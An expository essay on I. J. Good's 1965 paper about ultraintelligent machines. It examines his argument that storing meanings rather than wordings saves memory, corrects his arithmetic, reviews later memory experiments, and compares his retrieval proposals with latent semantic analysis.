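# I. J. Good's "economy of meaning" argument of 1965 and whether it anticipated language-centred AI

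## What Good's paper says about language and meaning

The economy of meaning is an argument about why a brain or a thinking machine would store what sentences mean rather than the sentences themselves. The British statistician I. J. Good made it in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. People can word the same fact in many ways. A memory that holds the fact once, in some physical form, has less to store and search through than one that holds every wording. Good thought that brains came to represent meaning because of this saving, and that the builders of an intelligent machine would need it too. He concluded that semantics, the study of meaning, is relevant to designing such a machine.

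Good came to the subject from codebreaking and probability. He arrived at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in May 1941 and worked as the main statistician under Alan Turing and then two other section heads, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. Virginia Tech, his last university, described him in *In Memoriam* (2009) as one of the founders of modern Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics that starts from an initial probability and revises it as evidence comes in. He also advised IBM for a few weeks in 1958 and 1959 on information retrieval and on the Perceptron, an early learning machine made of artificial neurons. Retrieval and artificial neurons take up most of the 1965 paper.

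Good based the paper on two talks, one at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and one at the winter meetings of the IEEE in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. The usual citation is Good (1965), after the copyright date of volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, though some catalogues date the volume 1966.

### Where the argument sits in the paper

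Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beat everyone at mathematics but wrote worse novels than a good novelist would not qualify. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" in which such machines design still better ones. The paragraph is widely quoted, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, opens a monograph on the subject with it.

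The paper runs from page 31 to page 88, including references. Its section on the economy argument, "The Economy of Meaning", has only two paragraphs, starting on page 77 and ending on page 78, where the conclusions begin. An earlier section, "Communication as Regeneration" (pages 37 to 40), prepares for the argument by describing how a receiver replaces a noisy signal with a clean one. Good spends about eleven pages on recall and document retrieval, and about twenty on a theory of how groups of neurons might carry thought.

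Good explains that he could keep his last sections on meaning short because he had already covered much of the material in earlier ones, so their length slightly understates how much of the paper concerns meaning. He states the economy thesis in the introduction, at the end of the second section, and in the conclusions. The famous passage on the intelligence explosion is even shorter than the sections on meaning. The economy of meaning is a recurring theme, but the paper's main subject is how a brain, or a machine built somewhat like one, recalls things.

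### The machine Good had in mind

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, which is a mass of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, joined by connections whose strengths change as the machine learns. He imagined giving each unit a tiny short-range radio, so that two units tuned to nearly the same frequency would count as connected. Such a machine would be "ultraparallel", his word for having huge numbers of parts at work at once. He was fairly confident of this, but allowed that computers made of reliable components might not need it.

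Good based his account of the brain on a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb proposed that the unit of thought is a cell assembly, a large group of neurons spread across the cortex that fire together for a fraction of a second and stand for one element of consciousness. In Good's version, a single assembly often stands for a word or a familiar phrase, so a ten-second sentence would correspond to a chain of about twenty assemblies. Good also added subassemblies to the theory, smaller groups of neurons that stay active after the full assembly has stopped firing.

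In communication, a signal has redundancy when it contains more than the minimum needed to carry its message, as when a speaker reads out a telephone number twice. The surplus lets a listener recover the message despite noise, and Good thought redundancy was part of the reason the brain works so well even though its neurons sometimes fail. Logic distinguishes a statement, which is a particular wording, from the proposition it expresses. For the economy argument, Good defines a proposition as a class of logically equivalent statements, so "the ferry leaves before the bus" and "the bus leaves after the ferry" are two statements but one proposition.

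Economy was a practical concern for Good because he expected the machine to be expensive. He estimated that simulating all of a human's neurons, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, might cost $100 billion. He cited an economist's estimate that J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. But he doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of Keynes's estimated worth on building one. That is £100 million, or about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, several hundred times less than the $100 billion estimate. A builder with that budget would need to find savings, and Good thought the representation of meaning offered a large one.

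### Why the machine should handle ordinary language

In the second section, Good argues that the machine must either handle ordinary language very well or be able to learn to, whether or not it is ultraparallel. He gives four reasons.

The first two arguments concern teaching. A human instructor will have to educate the machine, and can do so much faster in ordinary language. Later the machine will need language to teach the instructor, also rapidly. Both arguments are about communication between the machine and people, so they would hold even if the machine did its own thinking in a quite different medium.

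As his third reason, Good says it is "very possible" that natural languages, or something more like them than like formal logic, are an essential ingredient of scientific imagination, which would make language part of the thinking itself. This is probably the most interesting sentence in the passage for a reader who wants to find modern AI in the paper, but Good cites no evidence for it and does not explain what language would contribute to imagination. His fourth reason is that people will ask for linguistic work, including translations and perhaps "fine prose and poetry at high speed".

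Good estimates that no one can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. Computers of the early 1960s could already store that many without much difficulty, but finding the right one was hard. He writes that human memory "reveals its near magic" in recall. When handling language, a machine would therefore have more trouble retrieving what was relevant than storing what it had read or heard.

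Good says that a machine is unlikely to become fluent if its designers ignore semantic questions. He also observes that people who have read or listened to an exposition often remember its meaning for a long time, but seldom its wording. He treats this as a clue to how an efficient memory works, and offers the economy argument to explain it.

### How strong the claim is

In the introduction, Good argues that "semantics is relevant to the design of" an ultraintelligent machine, a more modest claim than the phrase "economy of meaning" might suggest. He reasons that such a machine will need some physical embodiment of meaning, that this embodiment arose in the brain for reasons of economy, and that economy matters in any engineering project, most of all in a very expensive one. Near the end, he says he discussed meaning mainly to strengthen the case that semantics is relevant to artificial intelligence.

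Good's wording is firmer in the conclusions, where he predicts that the machine will be highly skilled with language and will work with the meanings of propositions, because doing so brings "a necessary economy, just as it does in man". He means that a machine which stored every wording separately would waste impractical amounts of storage and effort. He does not say that handling meanings makes a machine intelligent, and he never calls meaning the key to ultraintelligence in the paper. He puts more emphasis on other things. He writes that simulating human methods of recall would be "a big step toward ultraintelligence", and he counts getting a neural machine to form abstractions, such as the idea of a vehicle from experience of buses and ferries, among the most vital problems in its design.

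He also identifies work that a machine could do without semantics. Good grants that computer translation, an active field when he wrote, can make some progress with formal methods: looking words up in a dictionary, parsing the sentence, and using statistics of the context to choose between the senses of an ambiguous word. He thinks perfect translation will probably require more. Short-term memory is another exception. Good cites experiments in which people recalled sequences of up to fifty words about as well when the words made no sense as when they did, provided that each word in the nonsense was a likely successor to the five before it. He ties the economy argument to long-term recall in particular because familiar word order helped as much as meaning over such a short span.

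Good says that semantics is relevant to the design. His most important qualification, which follows immediately, is that the designers may not need to know semantics in detail, because the network "will largely take care of it". For this to work, the designers must choose the network's parameters correctly and connect it properly to its senses and its means of action. The machine can then learn from experience through reward and punishment, and teaching it will resemble teaching a child. An instructor who knows some semantics will have an advantage, though not necessarily a bigger one than a child's teacher would get from the same knowledge. Later in the paper, Good says that the designers would have to solve all the problems of semantics if they instead invented a standardised language in which every proposition has exactly one form, but not if they used a neural network.

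If the network will pick up meaning by itself, it is not obvious why its designers should study meaning at all. Good's answer, as far as he gives one, is that his theory of how neurons might embody meaning provides "at least intuitive justification" for believing that a network could learn semantics in the first place. He hoped that more quantitative theory and experiment would prove or disprove it. He therefore claims that the study of meaning is relevant to the general shape of the machine, because it gives the designers a reason to build something that can form and store meanings efficiently without their having to write the meanings in.

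Good himself qualifies all of this. He does not promise a blueprint or apologize for speculating, and he introduces his conclusions as primarily his own opinions. One is that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. He also allows that the first such machine might not use a vast neural network, in which case he hopes the theory will still be of some use to psychology.

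One remark in the middle of the paper counts against any reading that puts language first. Good writes that before words mean anything to a baby learning to speak, it has to become familiar with part of the world of objects and with the sounds of speech. It begins to associate the two only later. He considers this early ability not much more remarkable than what lower animals achieve, but more remarkable than anything later in the child's intellectual development. If that is right, he adds, most of the struggle will lie in constructing "a machine with the intelligence of an ape".

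Since apes do not talk, Good's remark about them implies that most of the work comes before language, in perceiving and sorting the world, and that talk is a comparatively late and easy addition. His guess about costs is consistent with this view. He thought it fairly probable that, if anyone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, doubling the money would make it ultraintelligent. The ape remark is conditional, and Good presents its premise as an opinion, but it is the closest he comes to ranking the difficulties, and he does not rank language or meaning as the hardest.

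## The economy argument, step by step

### Regeneration, from pulses to meanings

Good bases the argument on communication engineering. A source, such as a voice or a telegraph key, produces a signal. The sender encodes it, usually by a fixed rule, and the channel adds noise, so the same message arrives in a slightly different shape each time. If the possible messages differ enough and the noise is mild, the received signals fall into clumps, one for each possible message. The receiver works out which clump a signal belongs to and replaces it with the clean original. Good calls this regeneration, a word engineers already used for reshaping square pulses. For example, if a line carries pulses of either zero or five volts, a repeater that receives 4.2 volts sends on five, which removes the error.

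Regeneration loses some information. The repeater does not record that it received 4.2 volts rather than 4.9, although the lower reading was weaker evidence that the sender meant five. In a second form, probabilistic regeneration, the receiver replaces the signal with probabilities for the items it may have come from. A listener on a windy quay might keep a 70 percent chance of "ferry" and a 30 percent chance of "fairy" until the speaker says more. This keeps more information than a firm choice and requires more processing afterwards, though still less than keeping the whole garbled sound would. In Good's view, a rational receiver would estimate the probability of each hypothesis and then allow for the value of acting on it. But calculation also takes effort, which is why he thinks both forms of regeneration are useful.

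Speech goes through several such stages. Good defines a spoken word as a clump of sounds whose blurred edges depend on the speaker, the listener and the context. A listener who hears any sound in the clump replaces it with the word, and tends to remember the word and forget the exact sound, which leaves less to store and process. Much the same happens with individual speech sounds (phonemes), sentences and longer passages. Expectation helps the listener choose between possible interpretations. Good mentions a trick for selling speech synthesisers, which is to tell the audience beforehand what the machine will say so that they find it easy to understand.

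A listener cannot make a final decision at each stage before starting the next. If she identified each phoneme separately with 95 percent accuracy, she would get an entire ten-phoneme phrase right only about 60 percent of the time, and the later stages would build on her mistakes. Good points out that every all-or-nothing decision loses information, and that a machine that made one at every level would understand only people who spoke with "priggish accuracy". People often wait to decide on a phoneme until they know the word from context. Good concludes that a machine for understanding speech must either pass probabilities from level to level or depart from a strict bottom-to-top order. For most purposes, he expects a compromise between firm and probabilistic regeneration to work best.

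Good treats grasping the meaning as the last stage in the series. The listener has already replaced sounds with words and words with a sentence. She now replaces the sentence with its meaning, which again leaves her less to retain. Good also extends the term to recalling a proposition and thinking of a new one. He suspects that people have overlooked this economy because they associate meaning with the metaphysics of consciousness, where they do not expect economy to matter.

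The last stage differs from the earlier ones because the variation it discards may be part of the message. A mumbled "ferry" is a damaged copy of a word, and a listener who restores the word loses little that she wants. But "the bus leaves after the ferry" is not a damaged copy of "the ferry leaves before the bus". The speaker chose that wording, perhaps because she was waiting for the bus. In terms of Good's model, this variation comes from the encoding, where the sender may have introduced it on purpose.

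Regeneration also has purposes other than economy. A repeater restores pulses to stop errors from building up along the line, whether or not this saves storage. Good calls economy "the function" of regeneration when he makes the argument, but "a function" of it in his conclusions. The weaker version is enough for his argument, which requires only that replacing sentences with meanings saves effort.

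### A hundred wordings, ten thousand links

Good supports that premise with arithmetic that does not depend on the comparison with pulses. If people can word each proposition in a hundred ways, and the brain represents each wording separately, it needs a hundred representations for each proposition. To associate two propositions, such as "the ferry is late" and "the last bus has gone", it needs 100 × 100, or 10,000, links instead of one, because any wording of the first may need to call up any wording of the second. Storing propositions by their meanings therefore saves a factor of 100 on the propositions and a factor of 10,000 on the associations.

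Good calls the figure of 100 "a pure guess", but still thinks the advantage of storing meanings must be tremendous. He applies the larger factor to long-term recall because a person trying to recall one fact usually needs to have several others in mind.

The factor of 10,000 leaves out the links a memory that stores meanings would need to get from each wording to the right meaning. The most obvious way is to link every wording to its proposition. Good does not count these links, and the following correction is not in his paper. Let there be P propositions, k wordings of each, and N associations between propositions. Storing every association between separate wordings takes k²N links. If the memory stores meanings instead, it needs N links between them and kP links from wordings to meanings, so the saving is k²N / (N + kP). With a million propositions and Good's hundred wordings of each, the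 results are as follows.

| Associations between propositions | Links if every wording is separate | Links if meanings are stored | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 billion | 101 million | about 99 times |
| 50 million | 500 billion | 150 million | about 3,300 times |
| 1 billion | 10 trillion | 1.1 billion | about 9,100 times |

The saving approaches Good's figure of 10,000 only when the average proposition has far more than a hundred associations. With one association each, the saving is about a hundredth of that figure. This is still large, so the correction affects his estimate much more than his conclusion.

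His other factor, the 100 for the propositions themselves, is harder to defend. A memory that keeps a link for every wording must also keep every wording, so it saves no storage. It saves storage only if it can work out a sentence's meaning from a vocabulary and a grammar, which it stores once and uses for all propositions. Good's stages of regeneration, which lead up from sounds to sentences, describe how a listener does part of this work. The arithmetic therefore depends on the preceding theory of understanding more than its brief presentation suggests.

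Research on machine translation suggests that Good's guess of 100 is much too low for written prose. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, built a tool that let annotators record very many correct translations of a sentence as a compact network, and reported that naturally occurring sentences have billions of them. *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* (2018) gives a more cautious figure for a collection of such networks covering 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences. It reports up to hundreds of thousands of English translations for each sentence, which are only a subset of the possible ones. A sentence with ten places where the writer can choose between two expressions has 1,024 wordings, and one with thirty has more than a billion. The numbers would be lower by a logician's standard of equivalence, which is stricter than a translator's, and for short remarks, which have fewer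 variants than newspaper sentences.

That seems to help him, since a larger k means a larger saving, but it also exposes a weakness in the comparison. No brain could store a billion wordings of each fact, so storing them all was never a real alternative to storing meanings. A more plausible alternative is a memory that keeps one wording of each fact, the one its owner happened to hear. It needs no more entries than a memory of meanings, and both of Good's factors disappear. The difficulty arises at retrieval instead, when someone asks about the ferry in different words and the memory has to match the question to the stored sentence.

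Good considered using a single representative sentence to stand for all its equivalents. He thought this would be better than storing the whole class, but it would need a standardised language with one form for each proposition. He wrote that designing such a language might take an ultraintelligent machine.

In another rival scheme, different wordings share parts. Dreyer and Marcu's compact representations, for example, encode exponentially many translations. Good rules out such sharing by supposing that each statement has an "entirely distinct" representation. Because these rivals also save storage, his case against them has to rest on processing. He says that meaning saves "information handling" as well as space, but he doesn't estimate how much handling it saves.

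### Statements that are almost equivalent

Counting propositions requires sorting statements into separate groups, each containing all the statements with the same meaning. This works only if equivalence is transitive: if one statement is equivalent to a second, and the second to a third, the first must be equivalent to the third. Good concedes that rewordings with this property are rare in ordinary language. "He is thrifty" can be reworded as "he is careful with money", then as "he doesn't like spending", and after a few more steps as "he is a miser". Each step looks harmless, but the last statement is an insult and the first is not. Such a chain contains no definite number of propositions, so the number of wordings for each proposition is also indefinite.

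Good uses logical equivalence for the calculation. It is transitive, but it is a poor guide to what people mean. Two statements are logically equivalent if neither could be true without the other, so all theorems of mathematics are equivalent, because none of them could be false. If equivalent statements meant the same thing, a pupil who learned that seven plus five is twelve would have learned all of number theory.

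Good does not try to repair the definition. He introduces the hundred wordings only "for the sake of argument". Earlier in the paper, he rejects classes of equivalent statements as too unwieldy for a machine to use, and looks instead for a representation of meaning in the internal workings of the brain or machine. This allows meanings to be more or less close to each other.

The economy argument can still hold if listeners treat near-equivalents as the same for most purposes, and they plainly do. But the size of the saving then depends on how much difference the listener or reader can safely ignore, which is less for a lawyer with a contract than for a passenger with a timetable.

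### What people remember

For human memory, Good relies mainly on the everyday observation that people remember meaning longer than wording. His exception for short-term memory comes from the experiment he cites on verbal recall, reported in Miller and Selfridge's *Verbal Context and the Recall of Meaningful Material* (1950). Miller and Selfridge read lists of 10, 20, 30 and 50 words to twenty people, mostly students at Harvard and Radcliffe, who immediately wrote down what they remembered. The lists ranged from random words to passages of real prose. To make the lists in between, the experimenters showed a few words to one person, who used them in a sentence. They added the next word of that sentence to the list, dropped the first of the words they had shown, and passed the new sequence to someone else. In a "fifth-order" list, each word followed naturally from the four before it, though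 Good gives the number as five. These lists sound like English but make no sense, such as "house to ask for is to earn our living".

People recalled fifth-order and seventh-order nonsense about as well as real prose on the 50-word lists, and even third-order nonsense about as well on the 20-word lists. Miller and Selfridge concluded that prose is easy to learn because it preserves familiar short-range associations between words, rather than because it is meaningful in itself. They had only two lists of each kind and length, and blamed most of the irregularities in their results on quirks of particular lists. They also scored people on the words they wrote down, so someone who remembered the sense in different words got no credit.

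Later work on sentences suggests that Good conceded too much with this exception. *Very short-term conceptual memory* (Potter, 1993) describes experiments in which words appeared one at a time on a screen. At twelve words a second, people recalled on average at most 2.6 words from a list of unrelated nouns, but they could repeat a fourteen-word sentence almost perfectly at ten or twelve words a second. If they had seen a synonym of one of its words in a separate task, they often put the synonym into the sentence by mistake. Potter argues that people keep the meaning and rebuild the sentence from it, favouring words they have used or seen recently. She calls this regeneration, a term Good might also have used. The sound of the words also affects recall, at least when recall is immediate. If Potter is right, people rely on meaning to remember a sentence within a second or so of reading it,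 much earlier than Good's argument required.

An experiment in 1967 supported Good's observation that people remember meaning better than wording. Ninety-six people listened to 24 recorded passages and, after each one, heard a test sentence that either repeated a sentence from the passage or altered it slightly. Some alterations changed the meaning, and others changed only the form, for instance by turning an active sentence into a passive one. Listeners detected both kinds well when tested immediately after the original sentence. After another 80 to 160 syllables of the passage, or a few sentences, they still noticed changes of meaning but did little better than chance on most changes of form.

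Psychologists long drew too strong a conclusion from this, that people discard the wording once they have understood it. Gurevich and Johnson (2010), in *Incidental verbatim memory for language*, found that people who had heard a 300-word text once, with no warning of a test, could recognise and recall whole sentences from it at rates above chance. Six days later, the same people reused some of the sentences when describing scenes, without being asked to remember anything.

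Kuhbandner (2020), in *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, tested 41 students, also without warning, on 32 pages of a book they had read. They saw two versions of each page, differing in one unimportant word, and had to say which they had read. After a correction for lucky guesses, they remembered about 21 percent of the words immediately and 7 percent a week later. The second figure is fragile because it corresponds to choosing correctly about 54 times in 100, when guessing would give 50.

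These results, in which a little of the wording survives, are compatible with Good's argument, because he did not think that the brain stores only meanings. He allowed that a listener who notices some other significant property of a sound may remember that as well, and he wrote that the economy "is not parsimonious", since some redundancy remains in memory and often fades with time. Remembering wording is also useful, because wording carries emphasis, tone and politeness that a bare proposition leaves out, and a machine that Good expected to write fine poetry could hardly do without it.

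Experiments with whole stories bear on recall, where Good thought the economy of meaning mattered most. In *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives*, Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2023) gave each of eight stories, 18 to 130 clauses long, to about 200 people. Half retold the story, and half judged whether particular clauses had appeared in it. Another group, given the clauses in shuffled order, recalled far fewer of them but recognised them about as well. When retelling a shuffled story, people tended to restore the original order of events. These results fit Good's emphasis on associations between facts, but the false clauses in the recognition test were new rather than paraphrased, so the results do not separate memory for meaning from memory for wording.

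Good's arithmetic does not cover the way people summarize stories when they retell them. Zhong, Can and colleagues (2024), in *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory*, compared how 100 people retold each of 11 stories, the longest of 194 clauses. The retellings grew more slowly than the stories, because in a longer story people used one clause to sum up a longer stretch. The researchers model memory for a story as a tree in which each point divides into up to four finer points and recall goes no deeper than the fourth level. A retelling would then level off at 64 clauses (4 × 4 × 4), however long the story.

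Good's economy comes from merging different wordings of one fact, which in principle loses no facts, whereas a summary leaves some out. The experiments on gist therefore support the general idea that keeping meaning reduces how much memory has to store, but part of the reduction they show comes from forgetting detail, and counting equivalent statements cannot measure that part.

### Economy and intelligence

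A memory can be economical without being intelligent, and Good does not claim otherwise. A library saves work by filing ten copies of a book under one catalogue entry, but this does not give it any understanding of the book. The saving also does not prove that brains developed meaning for the sake of economy, since a useful effect of a trait need not be the reason it evolved. Good calls this evolutionary explanation possible, then jokes that, metaphysically, the function of evolution might be to attain understanding.

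A better argument from the arithmetic to intelligence would rely on learning, but Good does not make it in his two paragraphs on economy. A memory that stores each wording separately would have to acquire its 10,000 links between two facts one at a time, and it would connect a late ferry with a missed bus only in phrasings it had already encountered. A memory that stores meanings can learn the connection once and apply it to a new sentence. Good mentions in his introduction that people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, and this would be a modest example. But the memory must first recognise that the new sentence states a fact it already holds, and the economy argument assumes that ability.

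## How a machine would hold meaning, in Good's proposals

To recognise a familiar fact in a new sentence, a machine needs some physical record of what sentences mean. Good starts with a diagram from the philosophy of language, a triangle that joins a thought, a word and a thing. He adds a fourth corner for the engram, the physical trace of the word in the brain. In most of his technical proposals, he tries to work out what that trace might be. The proposals deal with both whole statements and single words. Some would run on a library's computer and others in a network of neurons, and he never fully connects them.

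### Equivalent statements, behaviour and cows

A machine could represent the meaning of a statement by the class of all statements equivalent to it. Good compares this with Frege and Russell's definition of numbers, in which three is the class of all collections that match "Newton, Gauss and Bardot" member for member. Because the method refers only to language, not the outside world, he thought it might suit a reasoning machine with few senses or limbs. But he found such classes too unwieldy, and a machine that held every wording of every fact would save nothing. A standardised language with one form for each proposition would bring machine translation of technical literature close to perfection, but he thought designing one might even be logically impossible.

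For people, meaning concerns the outside world or an imaginary one, which neither of these schemes addresses. Behaviourists identified the meaning of a statement with its effects on what people do. Good took this view seriously and cited a finding that when people think of an action, electrical activity appears in the muscles that would perform it. He expected the behavioural view to help whoever educated the machine, but a designer has to decide what to put inside it, and behaviour alone does not determine that.

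Good's preferred account starts with words. The philosopher John Wisdom had argued that people call something a cow if it has enough of the properties of a cow, though perhaps no single property is essential. Good turns this into a calculation in which an object belongs to the class of cows if some function f(p₁, p₂, …, pₘ) is positive, where each p is the probability that the object has a particular quality. He does not specify the function. A simple choice would be to add up the probabilities, giving more weight to qualities that are better evidence of a cow, and subtract a threshold, so that a cow that had lost a leg could still score above zero.

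The probabilities depend on further qualities in the same way, and the reasoning can be circular. A brown patch is more likely to be a cow if it has four projections that look like legs, and a projection is more likely to be a leg if it is attached to something like a cow than to something like a table. Good accepts this circularity because he thinks a definition by repeated adjustment will fit well into models of the nervous system. He also admits that the passage confuses defining a cow with recognising one, and says this was deliberate.

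### Ferry, bus and fare

Good uses the term "statistical semantics" for the study of statistical associations among words, among things, and between the two. Weaver (1949) probably introduced the phrase in a memorandum on computer translation. In Good's account, an ideal statistical dictionary would contain two tables. One would give P(word | object), the probability that a speaker will use a certain word for a certain object. The other would give P(object | word), the probability that a speaker who uses the word means that object.

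The two probabilities can differ a good deal. Suppose an island newspaper calls the car ferry "the ferry" 30 times and "the boat" 10 times, and also uses "boat" 50 times for fishing boats. The probability of the word "boat" given the car ferry is 10/40, or 0.25, while the probability of the car ferry given the word "boat" is 10/60, or about 0.17. Ordinary dictionaries give a rough indication of such probabilities when they mark a word as rare or slang.

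To collect the counts, Good's dictionary maker has to "take linguistic texts, understand them", and record which object each word designates, so the method relies on someone who already knows the language. In Good's account, a child gets the same information from experience. The child first treats a word as a property of an object, much like the object's look or smell, and later learns associations between words.

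Those later associations are too numerous to measure directly. An educated person's vocabulary of about 30,000 words contains some 450 million pairs, and no practical sample of language is large enough to show how strongly every pair is associated. Yet people who have never put "ferry" and "fare" together can still see that they go together as "bus" and "fare" do. Good suggests using the figure for "bus" and "fare" to estimate the association between "ferry" and "fare", because "ferry" and "bus" belong to the same clump, a group of words that appear alongside similar words. He counts this inference as a use of semantics, and contrasts it with simple learning machines of the time that relied on raw frequencies.

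### Clumps and eigenvectors

The machine still has to find the clumps. Good playfully called this subject botryology, and he describes a procedure for a library. It starts with a table of how often each index term occurs in each document. The computer adds a small constant to each count, so that none is zero, and takes logarithms. It then adjusts the rows and columns until each adds up to zero. A positive figure means that the term is more common in that document than the totals for the term and the document would suggest.

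The following invented table, in arbitrary units, has three terms and three documents.

| | Harbour guide | Island guide | City guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ferry | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| boat | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| bus | −3 | −3 | 6 |

Good's procedure starts by splitting the terms into two groups at random, say "ferry" in one and "boat" and "bus" in the other. It finds the split of the documents that best fits these groups, then the split of the terms that best fits the document groups, and repeats until nothing changes. In this example, it adds up each document's column, counting "ferry" as plus and the other terms as minus. The totals are 4, 2 and −6, so the harbour and island guides go together. Doing the same with the rows gives 6, 6 and −12, so "boat" joins "ferry" and the procedure stops. It can then divide each group again, and a looser cut-off lets the groups overlap. Good thought a computer of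 the next generation might manage this.

He also mentions a more ambitious method based on eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a square table of numbers is a direction that the table stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. If B is the adjusted table and B′ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, then BB′ compares terms with terms and B′B compares documents with documents. Good proposes finding the eigenvectors of both products, scaling each to unit length, and pairing them by eigenvalue. With w index terms, each term and each document gets a list of w numbers, one from each eigenvector. The relevance of a term to a document is the correlation between their lists.

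This looks very much like latent semantic analysis, a document retrieval method that Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues introduced 25 years later in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (1990). They too start from a table of terms and documents, and they give each term and document a list of numbers, or vector. They use singular value decomposition, which yields the same eigenvectors. They wanted to overcome the variety of wording that Good's economy argument depends on, and report that two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20 percent of the time.

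The difference is in what happens to the eigenvectors. Good keeps all of them and gives them equal weight. In the table above, the eigenvalues of BB′ are 81, 1 and 0, and the three terms get these vectors:

- ferry: (0.41, 0.71, 0.58)
- boat: (0.41, −0.71, 0.58)
- bus: (−0.82, 0, 0.58)

Multiplying the matching numbers for "ferry" and "boat" and adding the products gives 0.17 − 0.50 + 0.33 = 0. The result for "ferry" and "bus" is also zero, so both pairs of vectors are at right angles. "Ferry" is therefore no closer to "boat" than to "bus", although the rows for "ferry" and "boat" in the original table are nearly alike. This happens with any table, because a complete set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors always gives perpendicular term vectors. The calculation uses the cosine rather than an ordinary correlation, which first subtracts each vector's average and so would depend on the arbitrary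 signs of the eigenvectors. Leaving out the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero changes both cosines to −0.5, which still doesn't place "ferry" closer to "boat".

Good did not propose comparing terms this way, so the loss of similarity between words is not quite his error. But his measure of relevance is flawed too. In this example, with matching signs for the two sets of eigenvectors, "ferry" has a relevance of 1 to the harbour guide and 0 to the other two guides, although it is common in the island guide and rare in the city guide. The clumping procedure, which he mentions as more practical, does better because it searches for the strongest pattern first.

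Deerwester and colleagues weight each dimension by its importance and keep only the strongest, usually about 100. Keeping every weighted dimension would reproduce the original table. Discarding the weaker ones changes it, which they wanted because they regarded the original counts as an unreliable sample of the words that might have appeared. With only the strongest dimension of the small table, "ferry" and "boat" have the same position, and the figure for "ferry" in the island guide rises from 1 to 1.5.

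Their worked example uses nine titles of technical reports. "Human" and "user" never occur in the same title, but both appear with words such as "interface" and "computer". When the table is reduced to two dimensions, the cosine between them is about 0.9. Good wanted this inference for "ferry" and "fare", drawn from the words they both appear with rather than from direct experience.

Deerwester and colleagues tested their method on 1,033 medical abstracts. Increasing the number of dimensions from 10 to 100 raised the average precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, from 0.25 to 0.52. Matching words directly gave 0.45. On 1,460 information science abstracts, their method did no better than matching words. They acknowledge that the medical collection may have been unusually easy to divide into topics.

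Deerwester and colleagues do not cite Good. They do cite Harold Borko and Myrna Bernick, who in 1963 had applied a related technique, with 21 dimensions, to 260 abstracts, so the general approach was already being tried when Good wrote. Good did treat terms and documents alike, which Deerwester and colleagues found lacking in most earlier work. But they call their representation economical because a few dimensions replace many terms, and by that standard his proposal fails his own test of economy. For 30,000 terms, his vectors would need 900 million numbers for the terms alone, compared with 3 million if 100 dimensions were used.

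### A thirtieth of the cortex for each word

A library can store its tables as lists, but Good thought a machine that had to recall things as people do could not search long lists quickly enough. Giving each word its own artificial neuron would not help much, because the machine would need about 900 million built-in connections, one in each direction between every pair of words, and most of the machine would be idle at any moment. Good preferred distributed memory, in which many neurons represent each word and each neuron helps represent many words.

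The idea came from punched cards. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) describes an index in which each term has its own random pattern of holes. A librarian punches the patterns for all of a document's terms into one card, on top of each other. To find documents about ferries, she pulls out every card that has all the holes for "ferry". Some wrong cards come out by chance, but few if the cards are large enough.

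The cards can show the greatest variety of patterns when about half the positions are punched. If each term uses a fraction a of the positions and a card carries m terms, the chance that a position stays blank is (1 − a)ᵐ. This equals one half when a = 1 − 2^(−1/m). In the 1965 paper, Good takes m as 20, reasoning that Twenty Questions is a reasonably fair game. That makes a equal to 1 − 2^(−1/20), or about 0.034, which he rounds to a thirtieth. He puts the number of neurons in the cortex at five billion, so each word would involve about 170 million of them.

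Good calls this estimate "not much better than a guess". Ten terms on a card would have given an estimate of a fifteenth, and forty about a fifty-eighth. Still, he uses it to work out how complicated an association the brain could store. Two unrelated words would share about a nine-hundredth of the cortex by chance. Six words would share about seven neurons, and seven words would share less than one on average. He does not think this limit is a serious handicap, since statisticians can usually ignore interactions among so many things.

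### From one thought to the next

In Good's account, a cell assembly dominates the cortex for a quarter to half a second and suppresses other assemblies. It leaves subassemblies active, typically for about ten seconds, and these retain information about the recent past. The next assembly to fire depends on current sensory input, the assembly that has just fired, and all the subassemblies still active.

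Good illustrates this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of π. If the brain has one assembly for each digit, the last digit alone cannot determine the next, because a 5 is followed by different digits in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch they have learned, the last six are enough to determine the next. For example, 5 comes after 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6. Each digit leaves behind subassemblies that die out at different times, so those still active show which digits came before and how long ago.

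Two assemblies are associated to the extent that they share subassemblies. Good writes the push that A receives from B and C when they have just fired as |A.B| + |A.C| − |A.B.C|, where each term is the active strength that the assemblies in it share. He subtracts the last term to avoid counting the same subassemblies twice. For example, if "fare" shares a strength of 5 with "ferry" and 4 with "ticket", and all three share 2, the push towards "fare" is 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. A control region deeper in the brain also adds a push, and the assembly with the largest total is the most likely to fire.

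Good also needed the deeper control region to limit the spread of assemblies. Hebb's original theory had no inhibition, and his student Peter Milner pointed out that without it an assembly would spread until it filled the cortex, leaving no room for others. In Good's proposal, the control region sends out more inhibition as activity rises.

The theory also connects words with the world, because the assembly for a word shares subassemblies with those for its sounds and for experiences such as the taste of milk. When one assembly fires, it slightly excites others in its clump. If this happens often enough among the assemblies for buses, ferries and the like, a new assembly may form that stands for them all, and the word "vehicle" makes this more likely. Good thought this might be why a new abstraction feels like a flash of inspiration.

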